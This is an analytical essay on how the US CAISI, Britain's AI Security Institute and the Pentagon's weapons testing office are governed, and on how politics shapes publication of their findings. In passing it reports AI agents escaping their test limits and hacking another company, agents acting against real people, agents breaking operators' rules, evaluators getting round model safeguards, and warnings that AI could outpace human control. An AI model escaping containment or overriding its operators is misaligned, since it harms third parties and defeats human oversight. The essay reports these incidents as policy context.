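CAISI did publish some assessments after the reported instruction. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists one of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. On 23 July, CAISI and Britain's AISI released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models, which the assessment did not name, averaged 76.2%.

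Both assessments were of Chinese models, and the Kimi result was favorable to American companies. If officials would have withheld it had Kimi won, they were choosing what to publish based on the results, even though every published number may be correct. An innocent explanation is that anyone can download and test these two models, so a report on them reveals less than a report on an American model that its developer has not yet released. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing what CAISI has withheld.

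Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI, which still had no permanent director in November.

In September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The duties on its web page are still close to those Lutnick announced in 2025, so little seems to have changed besides the name.

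The lines of authority changed more. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leaders include the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and it answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force to Secure U.S. Lead*. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, cites two former officials who said somebody had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not identify. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions.

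Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. The story gives no example of a changed finding. It is fairly thin evidence of a new way to influence CAISI, since it relies on two people who have left the government. But the request would matter even if the White House office never commented on a draft. Staff have seen one director dismissed and another leave within months, and they may try to guess what the office wants.

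The story's claim that the center "has stopped publishing its research" also goes too far. In October CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On 24 November CAISI asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). CAISI still publishes guidance on how to test models, but news of its own test results has become scarce.

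### What two letters from Congress achieved

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Trump's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he backed the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure and welcomed the NSA's expertise. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the two officials to let CAISI continue its work and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He set no deadline and did not ask them to explain the instruction.

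Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, was more pointed. In a letter dated 13 August, he gave Lutnick until 1 September to answer four questions (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for the justification for removing both directors, taking down the testing agreements and blocking the reports. He also asked how the Commerce Department would respond to Kimi K3's weak safeguards and prevent similar trouble with later Chinese models, and how it would measure the risks of such models while CAISI had no permanent director.

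Khanna's last question was whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was to do this research and publish it "as appropriate". Relying on press reports, Khanna complained that recent evaluations of Chinese models no longer included such results. He was inconsistent about Fall's departure, writing in one paragraph of the letter that Fall resigned and in another that the White House "ousted" Fall.

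No reply to either letter is publicly known. The Associated Press reported in November that Congress had been asking why the reports stopped, but it offered no explanation. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

This attempt at accountability lacked the most important parts of Bovens's definition. Two legislators questioned the government's conduct, and Khanna judged it harshly, but no law required the officials to justify the pause to them, and neither letter mentioned any consequence for not answering. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but a single senator or a committee's senior minority member cannot do so alone.

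The letters did put the reported events on record and show that members of both parties wanted the findings published. Khanna addressed his questions to the secretary rather than CAISI's staff, much as Busuioc recommends when a principal may be using an agency to avoid blame. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared four weeks after Budd praised CAISI's comparisons with Chinese models, but there is no evidence that his letter prompted it.

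People outside Congress have a stronger instrument in the Freedom of Information Act, because an agency needs a legal exemption to withhold a record and the requester can sue. On 1 August the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release, but it would not disclose the text or name the companies taking part. Six days later the non-profit Protect Democracy asked for both in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). Protect Democracy did not ask for CAISI's findings, and the two main bills to put CAISI into law would exempt developers' confidential material from such requests.

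### The administration's case

The administration has said little in public about the pause, but it has a reasonable case for some secrecy. If CAISI reports that a model can exploit a certain kind of software flaw, criminals may learn which model to use before anyone has repaired the flaw. Even a simple ranking could help them choose. Budd, who wanted CAISI to publish, agreed that the government had to worry about adversaries stealing or disrupting American technology.

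This is a good reason to withhold details, but a weak one for withholding all results. The Kimi K3 assessment gave scores for cyberattack ability without naming the American models. Developers also disclose some similar information. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AISI found, but none from CAISI. CAISI's secrecy therefore keeps some knowledge from attackers, but it also leaves the American public dependent on the developers and a foreign government for information.

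Another argument is that elected leaders are responsible for national security and must make the final decisions. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models within ninety minutes, and lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models only days before the order, but CAISI's evaluations, according to Transformer, had little influence on a decision that senior officials and business leaders were fighting over.

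The administration was entitled to make that decision and to give CAISI's evidence little weight, but voters could not compare the decision with the evidence. If CAISI's tests supported the suspension, a short public summary would have strengthened the government's case. If they did not, voters had reason to ask what the government's grounds were. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice made a similar criticism to the Associated Press, saying officials should explain such consequential decisions in public. He also thinks treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

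Bringing CAISI closer to the White House might gain it influence and money, a serious argument given that it had little of either in June. Britain's experience offers some support. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer considers AISI the more influential institute. Access to leaders need not corrupt an evaluator if it sends them finished findings and they cannot stop it from sending the same findings to others. An informal reporting line does not provide that assurance, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials are using it to receive information or to give instructions.

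### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would put CAISI into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor is Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The 16 June draft would keep the center in NIST and have it test frontier systems, the most capable AI models, from the United States and foreign adversaries. American developers would still take part voluntarily, and the center would have no power to regulate them.

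The Secretary of Commerce, acting through the under secretary in charge of NIST, would appoint the director. The director would need suitable experience, but the draft sets no term of office, no grounds for dismissal and no cooling-off period for people from the industry. It does not require the secretary to explain a dismissal. The secretary would also appoint the staff, including up to 15 technical experts on special pay.

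Publication is optional, because the director "may" release any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". This would be a small improvement on the situation in 2026, since a director who wanted to publish could point to a law that gives the director that choice. But the secretary could then replace that director with someone who would publish less.

The center would also need a developer's consent to publish any information the developer had provided for its work. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. Without these protections, companies might refuse to hand over unreleased models.

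But the draft does not settle what counts as "information." On a narrow reading, the consent rule protects documents and trade secrets, and the center owns its test results. On a broad reading, the rule also covers whatever an unreleased model reveals under testing, so the developer that lent the model could block a finding, much as OpenAI could with METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. On either reading, the rule would seldom apply to Chinese models that the center can download for itself, so the center could publish unfavorable findings about Chinese models more easily than about American ones.

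Each year the secretary would report to the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee on the center's budget, its goals and how to measure them, staff shortages, international competition and worrying new capabilities. The report would also describe the center's consultations with other parts of government, including the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. This would give Congress a regular occasion to ask questions, which it lacked in 2026. However, the secretary, who may have caused the problem, would write the report, and it would not have to list withheld evaluations or give the reasons for withholding them.

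The draft also gives the center access to the White House. The director would join any process that the president's office convenes on AI policy, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. This would give the center the influence that supporters of closer ties want, through a channel that Congress had approved. The draft does not forbid informal channels.

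The whole section would expire five years after enactment. This sunset clause makes Congress reconsider the center on a date that does not depend on its findings. The renewal vote could still depend on them, since legislators might let the section lapse after an embarrassing report. Even so, this power is safer than a secretary's power to dismiss a director at any time, because using it would take many people acting in public on a date known in advance.

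The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 in late June, after replacing the draft with a revised version. The replacement made what the committee called "conforming and technical changes" and added work on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs and on AI systems that do AI research. The committee's summary mentions no change to appointment, dismissal, publication, consent or the sunset.

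Members argued mostly about CAISI's capacity. The bill authorises $20 million a year, which Obernolte himself called "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He offered amendments to raise the sum to $100 million and to lift the cap on technical experts, then withdrew both. According to Transformer, House rules kept the committee from going above $20 million. More money would let CAISI run more tests but would not give anyone a right to read the results.

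### The Senate bill and the Great American AI Act

Young and Cantwell's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a bipartisan Senate bill, would also establish the center within NIST. It gives the center the milder mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. The section on the center leaves NIST's director in charge, creates no separate head to appoint or protect, and sets no expiry date.

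The bill would require the center to develop and publish security tools and guidelines, but not assessments of particular models. Each company would decide which of the material it contributes is confidential, and only that company and the center could see the confidential material. NIST's director could release information in combined form, without identifying details, so a reader might learn that several leading models share a weakness but not which ones.

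Read literally, the limit on access would stop a White House office from looking through a developer's confidential test data, which H.R. 9363 would not do. The limit would also keep the data from a congressional committee or an auditor trying to find out whether the center had done its tests properly.

The bill involves auditors only in other matters. One section, in a part of the bill about regulatory barriers, directs the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, GAO, to identify risks and obstacles relating to AI and federal agencies. Another covers certifications and audits of temporary fellows, which could help expose conflicts of interest among people on loan from companies but would not examine the center's methods or political interference. The annual report to Congress on the center's work with outside organisations would cover only what those organisations had contributed.

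Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a much larger package, the Great American AI Act. It would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, authorise $100 million for it and have it license private verifiers. When Transformer described the draft, the two had not introduced it, and a dispute over how many state AI laws it would override had nearly ended its chances in the current Congress.

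Leaving NIST might raise the center's standing, but the commerce secretary would still oversee it, without a scientific agency between them. Some legislators have discussed moving the center to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. That would change which political appointee oversees the center. Giving the center a licensing role would give companies more reason to lobby that appointee.

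### Testing the bills against 2026

Neither of the introduced bills would have prevented much of what happened.

| Event in 2026 | AI Security and Innovation Act | Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Burns loses his post after four days | No protection: no limit on dismissal | No protection: no separate director |
| The Commerce Department takes testing agreements off its website | No duty to publish agreements | No duty to publish agreements |
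| Officials reportedly pause public assessments | Publication is optional | The center must publish tools and guidelines, but not assessments |
| Fall leaves and the post stays vacant | A three-month deadline, for the first director only | NIST's director is already in charge |
| The center gets a new name | The law fixes the name | The law fixes the name |
| Somebody asks staff to report informally to a White House office | A formal channel, but no ban on informal ones | No ban, but the office could not see developers' confidential material |

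Of these events, the renaming is the one both bills would most clearly have obstructed, and it did the least harm. The bills would still help the center by preventing an administration that disliked it from abolishing it without Congress. Transformer argues that this stability would also help the center recruit. But protecting the center's existence does not protect its findings. A permanent center with an obedient director could even be worse for the public than no center, if people were reassured by its silence.

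A few additions to H.R. 9363 would have made more difference. The most useful would require the director to publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed deadline, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If even the summary were too dangerous to publish, the director would tell the two committees in confidence what the center had withheld and why. This would accommodate the administration's security concerns, but officials could no longer lawfully impose a general pause by telephone. They might still disobey the law, as the history of the Pentagon's weapons testing office shows.

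The consent rule needs a sentence stating that the center's test results and conclusions are its own, even when a developer supplied the model. Some developers might then decline testing. The center could report their refusals publicly, which would put some pressure on them to take part, though perhaps not enough.

Removal is harder to address because the Constitution limits how far Congress can restrict the dismissal of executive officials. A more modest step would be to require that the committees receive written reasons within a few days. This would not have prevented Burns's dismissal, but the committees would have had part of the answer to Khanna's first question four months before he asked it. A cooling-off period that applied to every developer would have removed the most respectable reason for dismissing Burns.

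The bill could address the informal reporting line by requiring the center to record any contact with the White House about an unfinished evaluation and give the record to the committees. Officials could still ask for briefings, and the director could still warn them about an urgent danger. The record would include a request to soften a conclusion only if someone at the center was willing to write it down.

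## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AISI has no law of its own either. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in November 2023 and described it in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper that the technology secretary presented to Parliament, which did not have to vote on it. Legally, AISI is part of a government department, and a minister answers for it in Parliament.

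That department was Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and broke it up. On 22 July the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. Two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed it specifically in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. On 30 November, the footer of AISI's web page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still listed AISI as part of DSIT.

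Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, is responsible for AISI and attends Cabinet. He also leads the AI Taskforce, which sits in the same office and is meant to use AI to raise growth and transform public services. He therefore has to promote the technology and answer for the people who test whether it is dangerous. DSIT had the same conflict, but AISI now works much closer to the prime minister.

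### The chain of authority

| Decision | Who makes it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the director | The department | Civil service rules normally require an open competition; Parliament has no vote |
| Moving or dismissing the director | The department | Employment law, but no special grounds that protect an evaluator |
| Remit | The minister | No statute to amend |
| Budget | The Treasury and the department | Parliament approves departmental totals, not a separate sum for AISI |
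| Publication | AISI and the department | Security and agreements with developers; no duty to publish |
| Evidence to committees | The minister has the final say over which officials attend | Committees can summon witnesses but seldom force the issue |

AISI's director can be appointed without a committee's consent, unlike the head of Britain's budget forecaster. AISI's budget is several times CAISI's, but ministers can present the money in ways that make AISI's share hard to follow. In November 2026 they announced £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives no separate figure for AISI.

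The Civil Service Code, which has its legal basis in a 2010 Act, gives civil servants one protection that suits an evaluator. It requires them to base their advice on evidence and forbids them to ignore inconvenient facts. If a minister ordered a scientist to falsify a result, the scientist could complain to the independent Civil Service Commission. But the Code also forbids them to disclose official information without authority, so it protects honest advice to ministers much better than it protects publication.

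Officials who appear before select committees follow the Osmotherly Rules, government guidance under which they give evidence on behalf of their minister. In Bovens's terms, the minister is the actor who owes the account, and AISI's director is the minister's spokesman. The director can explain to MPs how a test worked but is not supposed to reveal what advice ministers rejected, which makes it hard for a committee to find out whether the minister has interfered.

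### A new name and a narrower remit

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, delivered on 14 February 2025, Kyle announced that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would have a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle insisted in DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with its founding promise. McKeon (2025) recalls in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* that Sunak had wanted it to explore all the risks of AI, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. AISI's chairman, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start, so the change may have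 made little difference to its daily work, but it still removed a subject on which the public might have expected findings.

Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He said other DSIT programmes were dealing with bias, and that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. He promised to keep both Houses informed and put a copy of the letter in their libraries.

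Kyle was exercising control over AISI's remit, which is legitimate for a minister, and there is no sign that he was suppressing a result. He also explained his decision to the committee, as Busuioc recommends principals do, but only after he had acted, so the committee could not have stopped him. His main reason was that AISI's staff are scientists and should not decide what counts as discrimination. That is a fair objection to letting them set the acceptable level of bias, but a weaker one to letting them measure it, since a tester can count how often a model rejects equally qualified applicants from different groups without deciding how large a difference the law should allow.

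### Two months to arrange a meeting

In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee was finishing an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) reports that Narayan gave evidence on 8 July, at what the chair, Liam Byrne, called the final panel. The committee also asked for time with AISI that month.

The committee heard nothing definite until September, when AISI offered a date in the party conference recess, while MPs would be away. On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. He asked for a date in a sitting week and a reply by 15 September, and sent a copy to Narayan.

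The committee was trying to hold AISI accountable, and nothing in the letter concerns what AISI should find. There is also no evidence that anyone was hiding a finding. AISI had changed departments in late July, and MPs are usually away for most of August, which may explain part of the delay. But if a committee has to wait two months for a date, it cannot question a body about fast-moving work while the answers are still useful.

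AISI did appear with senior officials on 13 October, at the first hearing of a new inquiry. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how MPs first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then put that evidence to the developers and asked how they work with AISI. This order was sensible because MPs could compare AISI's account with those of people who had no duty to speak for a minister.

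The reorganisation had made it less clear which committee should scrutinise AISI. Byrne's committee examines the business department and its public bodies, but AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office. Narayan has a post in both departments, so the committee can question him about AISI. Onwurah's committee was also writing to him. Its letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether developers' voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked another company. With several committees interested in AISI, each can reasonably assume that another will examine its budget and methods. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up of DSIT a mistake and urged Burnham to demand clearer responsibilities.

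### A letter about lost access

De Zoete sent Byrne a more informative letter later in September, about Anthropic's refusal to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" that nobody outside the United States had access. He added that AISI was in daily contact with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports.

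AISI was explaining itself to a forum, so this was a limited form of accountability. De Zoete passed on Anthropic's statement about who had access. The passages ITPro quotes do not cover whether Anthropic was reacting to AISI's earlier report, and AISI may have had no way to find out.

Much of the decision was also outside British authorities' control. ITPro cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their next models, including Claude Opus 5.5, until American authorities had tested them. A British committee can question AISI about lost access, but it cannot make a foreign government or company restore that access.

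Burnham, too, was asked in the Commons about the report that Anthropic had withheld its model, by the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, on 9 September. In the reply quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham did not answer the question, saying instead that AI poses risks to national security but could also help to keep people safe. A Cabinet Office spokesperson then told LBC that Britain had the best-funded institute of its kind in the world. Ministers are accountable to Parliament for AISI, but they can choose how fully to answer questions about it.

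### The prime minister publishes his briefing

On 29 November de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter on the risks of advanced AI. The next day he read from it to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other Commons committees. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors wrote that they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham told the MPs that he would publish the letter that afternoon.

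The Prime Minister's Office published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute: 29 November 2026* on the government's website that afternoon, as Burnham had promised, and AISI posted it too. According to Downing Street's statement, Burnham had asked AISI to publish it.

Because the letter was published, readers could immediately check conflicting accounts of what it said. A Reuters story, carried by The Straits Times as *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, attributes to AISI the statement that AI able to improve itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those words are Burnham's own comment between two quotations from the letter, and the passage he had just read calls the prospect "highly uncertain". The Reuters story also quotes a blunter sentence that Burnham did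 not read out, in which AISI found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Nobody has produced evidence that Burnham or his staff changed the letter, so as far as anyone can tell they did not direct the finding. AISI was not quite being held accountable either, because it was briefing its own minister rather than defending its work. Burnham was the one giving an account, and he used AISI's finding to justify a new policy. He wanted international agreement on human control of AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and the letter supported his case.

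The difficulty with publication on request is that the prime minister can withhold a letter that contradicts him. Suppose the directors had written that fears of self-improving AI were exaggerated, a day before he was due to call for global guardrails. He might have published that letter too, but nothing would have obliged him to. A publication duty would have required the letter to be published whatever it said. It would also make a lack of publications informative, which it currently is not. If AISI had to publish every formal risk assessment within a month, for example, an autumn without any would show either that it had made none or that somebody was breaking the law.

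AISI publishes much of its work voluntarily, including its account of how its own agents acted against real people in July 2026. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, DSIT promised that the *Frontier AI Trends Report* would appear regularly. But a minister could stop these publications with an instruction, as officials in Washington reportedly did to CAISI. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes "the government" as the report's publisher in one of its headings, which is legally correct.

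If a duty to publish covered every letter to the prime minister, directors might write more cautiously or phone instead. The duty should therefore cover test results and formal risk assessments and leave ordinary policy advice private. Under that rule, at least the passages in the 29 November letter about what AISI believes AI can do would have been published.

### Auditors, information requests and committees

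Because AISI is part of a government department, the usual checks on government can be applied to it. The National Audit Office, which audits departments for Parliament, can examine whether AISI is good value for money, but may not question the merits of the policy behind it. It does not appear to have published a study of AISI's performance. The Public Accounts Committee, which takes up the audit office's reports, has pressed DSIT on the government's own use of AI, but not on AISI. DSIT's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) told the committee in May that most of its deadlines for improving that use had slipped to the autumn or later.

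The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to AISI as part of the department. Anyone can ask for a record, and the department normally has twenty working days to reply. It may refuse on grounds that include national security, commercial interests, information that a company supplied in confidence and the making of government policy. For several of these, it must first weigh the public interest in disclosure. If it refuses, the requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal. Together, the exemptions could cover most of what an outsider would want, such as contracts with developers, results from unreleased models and briefings to ministers. The requester also has to know roughly what to ask for.

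A statute would not automatically make AISI more open. The 2022 Act that created ARIA, a research funding agency, did not make the agency subject to freedom of information law.

Select committees have come closest to examining AISI. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of legal powers to access models. None concerns the quality of AISI's work. MPs have treated AISI as a source of expertise on the developers and have asked much less about whether its tests find the dangers they are meant to find or justify their cost. As generalists, MPs would struggle to answer those questions without help, but they could commission specialists to review AISI's methods in confidence and report publicly on their quality. The review would carry no power over any individual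 finding.

### Plans for a law

Labour entered government in 2024 after promising in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that legislation would also turn AISI into an arm's-length body, one that ministers fund but do not run day to day. The government had not introduced such a bill by early December 2026.

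Kyle was asked in a parliamentary question in July 2025 whether he planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark, the junior minister who answered, said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use and that well-designed regulation would help Britain develop and adopt AI quickly, but she did not say yes or no (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In January 2026 a minister added in the House of Lords that AISI's findings would inform those regulators (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*).

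This argument is good for medical software or a bank's lending tool, where a specialist regulator knows what can go wrong. It is weaker for an unreleased general model. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a peer raised this problem on 16 June. The peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister replied that AISI's tests had helped the government advise companies on their defences, and again preferred to rely on sector regulators.

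The government's tone had shifted by the autumn. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not commit them to a bill.

In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes both MPs and peers, called for a single independent AI oversight body established by statute. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the body would receive concerns about AI, monitor harms, set codes of practice and impose sanctions. The committee pointed out that AISI has no statutory power and that regulators cannot test a system before release or block it.

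The business committee would keep the two roles apart. Under its plan, summarised in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause dangerous training and prohibit a release. This design protects findings better. If AISI could halt a release, each alarming result might cost a developer a lot of money, and the developer would have a strong reason to dispute the result as well as the penalty. Under the committee's plan, the developer could direct more of its lobbying at the regulator and ministers, who have to defend value judgements anyway.

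Both proposals deal mainly with the state's power over developers, which is also what the peers asked for in June. AISI's independence from ministers is a separate matter. A law could give AISI access to every frontier model in the country and still allow the Cabinet Office to shelve its reports and move its director. The law would need separate clauses on publishing reports and removing the director to protect AISI's findings.

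### The case for staying close to ministers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) owes much of its success to Downing Street. It grew out of a 2023 meeting there between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI describes itself as "a startup in the government". Its interim director before de Zoete came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

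The strongest argument for this arrangement is that it gives the institute influence. The letter of 29 November reached the prime minister directly, and within a day he had quoted it to Parliament and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. A body further from government might have published the same warning and waited months for a reply. CAISI's experience also suggests that an evaluator with little standing in government can be ignored in a crisis.

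This kind of influence is safest while the evaluator and the politician agree. After basing a policy on AISI's warning, Burnham announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. AISI's staff now have an interest in the success of the policy their evidence supports. If later tests weakened the case for that policy, the staff would have to tell a prime minister who had staked his G20 presidency on their earlier conclusion.

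Security clearance is a weaker reason for keeping AISI inside a department, because people outside departments can see secrets too. AISI's staff do need secret information about weapons and cyberattacks, and they work with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. But Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a judge, oversees the intelligence agencies with access to their classified records and does not answer to the ministers in charge of them.

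Ministers also credit AISI's good relations with developers for its early access to models. This was persuasive in June 2026, when the government could say that AISI was one of only a handful of bodies to have tested Mythos and Fable before release. By the end of September, Anthropic had withheld one model, and the White House had reportedly asked for others to go to American testers first. AISI's position in Downing Street prevented neither, and legal powers might not have either while the models stayed in the United States, though Britain could at least have made testing a condition of sale to British customers.

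Burnham could keep AISI close to government and still limit his own power over its findings, without waiting for an Act of Parliament. The ministerial direction, which British departments already use, is a suitable model. When a department's most senior official believes that a minister's spending plan is improper or poor value, the official asks for a written order before carrying it out, and the department normally publishes the order and sends it to the auditors. A similar rule could have AISI publish its reports on a fixed timetable. A minister who wanted to stop or delay a finding would have to sign an instruction with reasons, which would go to a named select committee, in confidence if necessary. A later prime minister could abolish the rule, but would have to do so in public.

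## The Pentagon's weapons testing office

No law protects the findings of CAISI or AISI, but one has protected those of a Pentagon evaluator since 1983. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which refers to both the director and the office) oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The office is part of the department that buys the weapons and defends them before Congress. DOT&E has long published annual reports identifying which weapons had problems. In 2025 the defence secretary cut most of the office's staff, and in 2026 the director took the reports off its public website.

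### Why Congress wanted another tester

American troops in Vietnam carried M16 rifles that jammed. The Army had known about the problem but rushed to issue the rifle without fixing it, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* The Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun also failed tests. The armed services ran their own tests, and a service that wanted a weapon had an incentive to pass it. In 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent testing office, according to a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026).

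Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the performance of the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, an armoured troop carrier. The dispute led Congress to also demand live-fire tests, in which crews shoot munitions at a vehicle to find out whether it and the people inside would survive. Defense News dates DOT&E's responsibility for these tests to 1986, but the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10* show that Congress added them to the director's duties in 1994. The lesson for other evaluators is that their remit can be too narrow, since a vehicle can drive and shoot well in every test even if nobody has tested what happens when a shell hits it.

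The services still carry out the tests, while the director reviews their plans, sends observers and assesses the results. The law has not ensured that every director did the job well. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, citing a 1988 audit, describes some directors who authorised compromised tests and inaccurate reports.

### What the statute protects

Section 139 of Title 10 governs the director. PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* gives the text as amended in December 2025.

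| Subject | Rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The president nominates a civilian on fitness alone, regardless of party, and the Senate must consent | The president decides who seems fit |
| Dismissal | The president may dismiss the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons | Any reason will do |
| Access | The director may see all the test records the office needs and send observers to tests | Somebody has to have time to read the records |
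| Reporting line | The director may address the secretary of defence without anyone's approval | The secretary may ignore the advice |
| Annual report | It goes to the secretary and Congress at the same time, by 31 January | The director decides how frank to be |
| Budget | The president's budget shows the office's money separately, and the secretary must request enough | Nobody has defined "enough" |

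Until 1993 the statute required the director to report to the secretary personally, "without intervening review or approval". Congress removed that requirement, and a year later gave the director the current right to communicate directly with the secretary. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons but not of the secretary, who is responsible for both the director and those officials.

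The 1983 law also barred the secretary from editing reports on individual weapons, which had to reach Congress in "precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as the secretary had received, along with any comments the secretary wished to make. Congress removed this rule from the director's statute in 1989. Simultaneous delivery gives the annual report much of the same protection, because the secretary has no chance to rewrite it before Congress receives it.

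The armed services see a draft, and the director must invite their comments and print them in an appendix. But the director sets the deadline and may publish without comments that are late. A service can publicly contradict a finding but cannot change or delay it. OpenAI had much more power over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, because the company had the right to approve the post.

The duty to publish the report comes from a separate section of the U.S. Code, section 122a. It requires the secretary, acting through the Pentagon's head of public affairs, to post on a public website, "to the maximum extent practicable", reports that the law requires the department to send to Congress. The duty does not cover a report containing classified information, or anything else that the secretary decides to withhold "in the interest of national security". The secretary can therefore withhold a whole report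 because of one sensitive paragraph.

### The cuts of 2025

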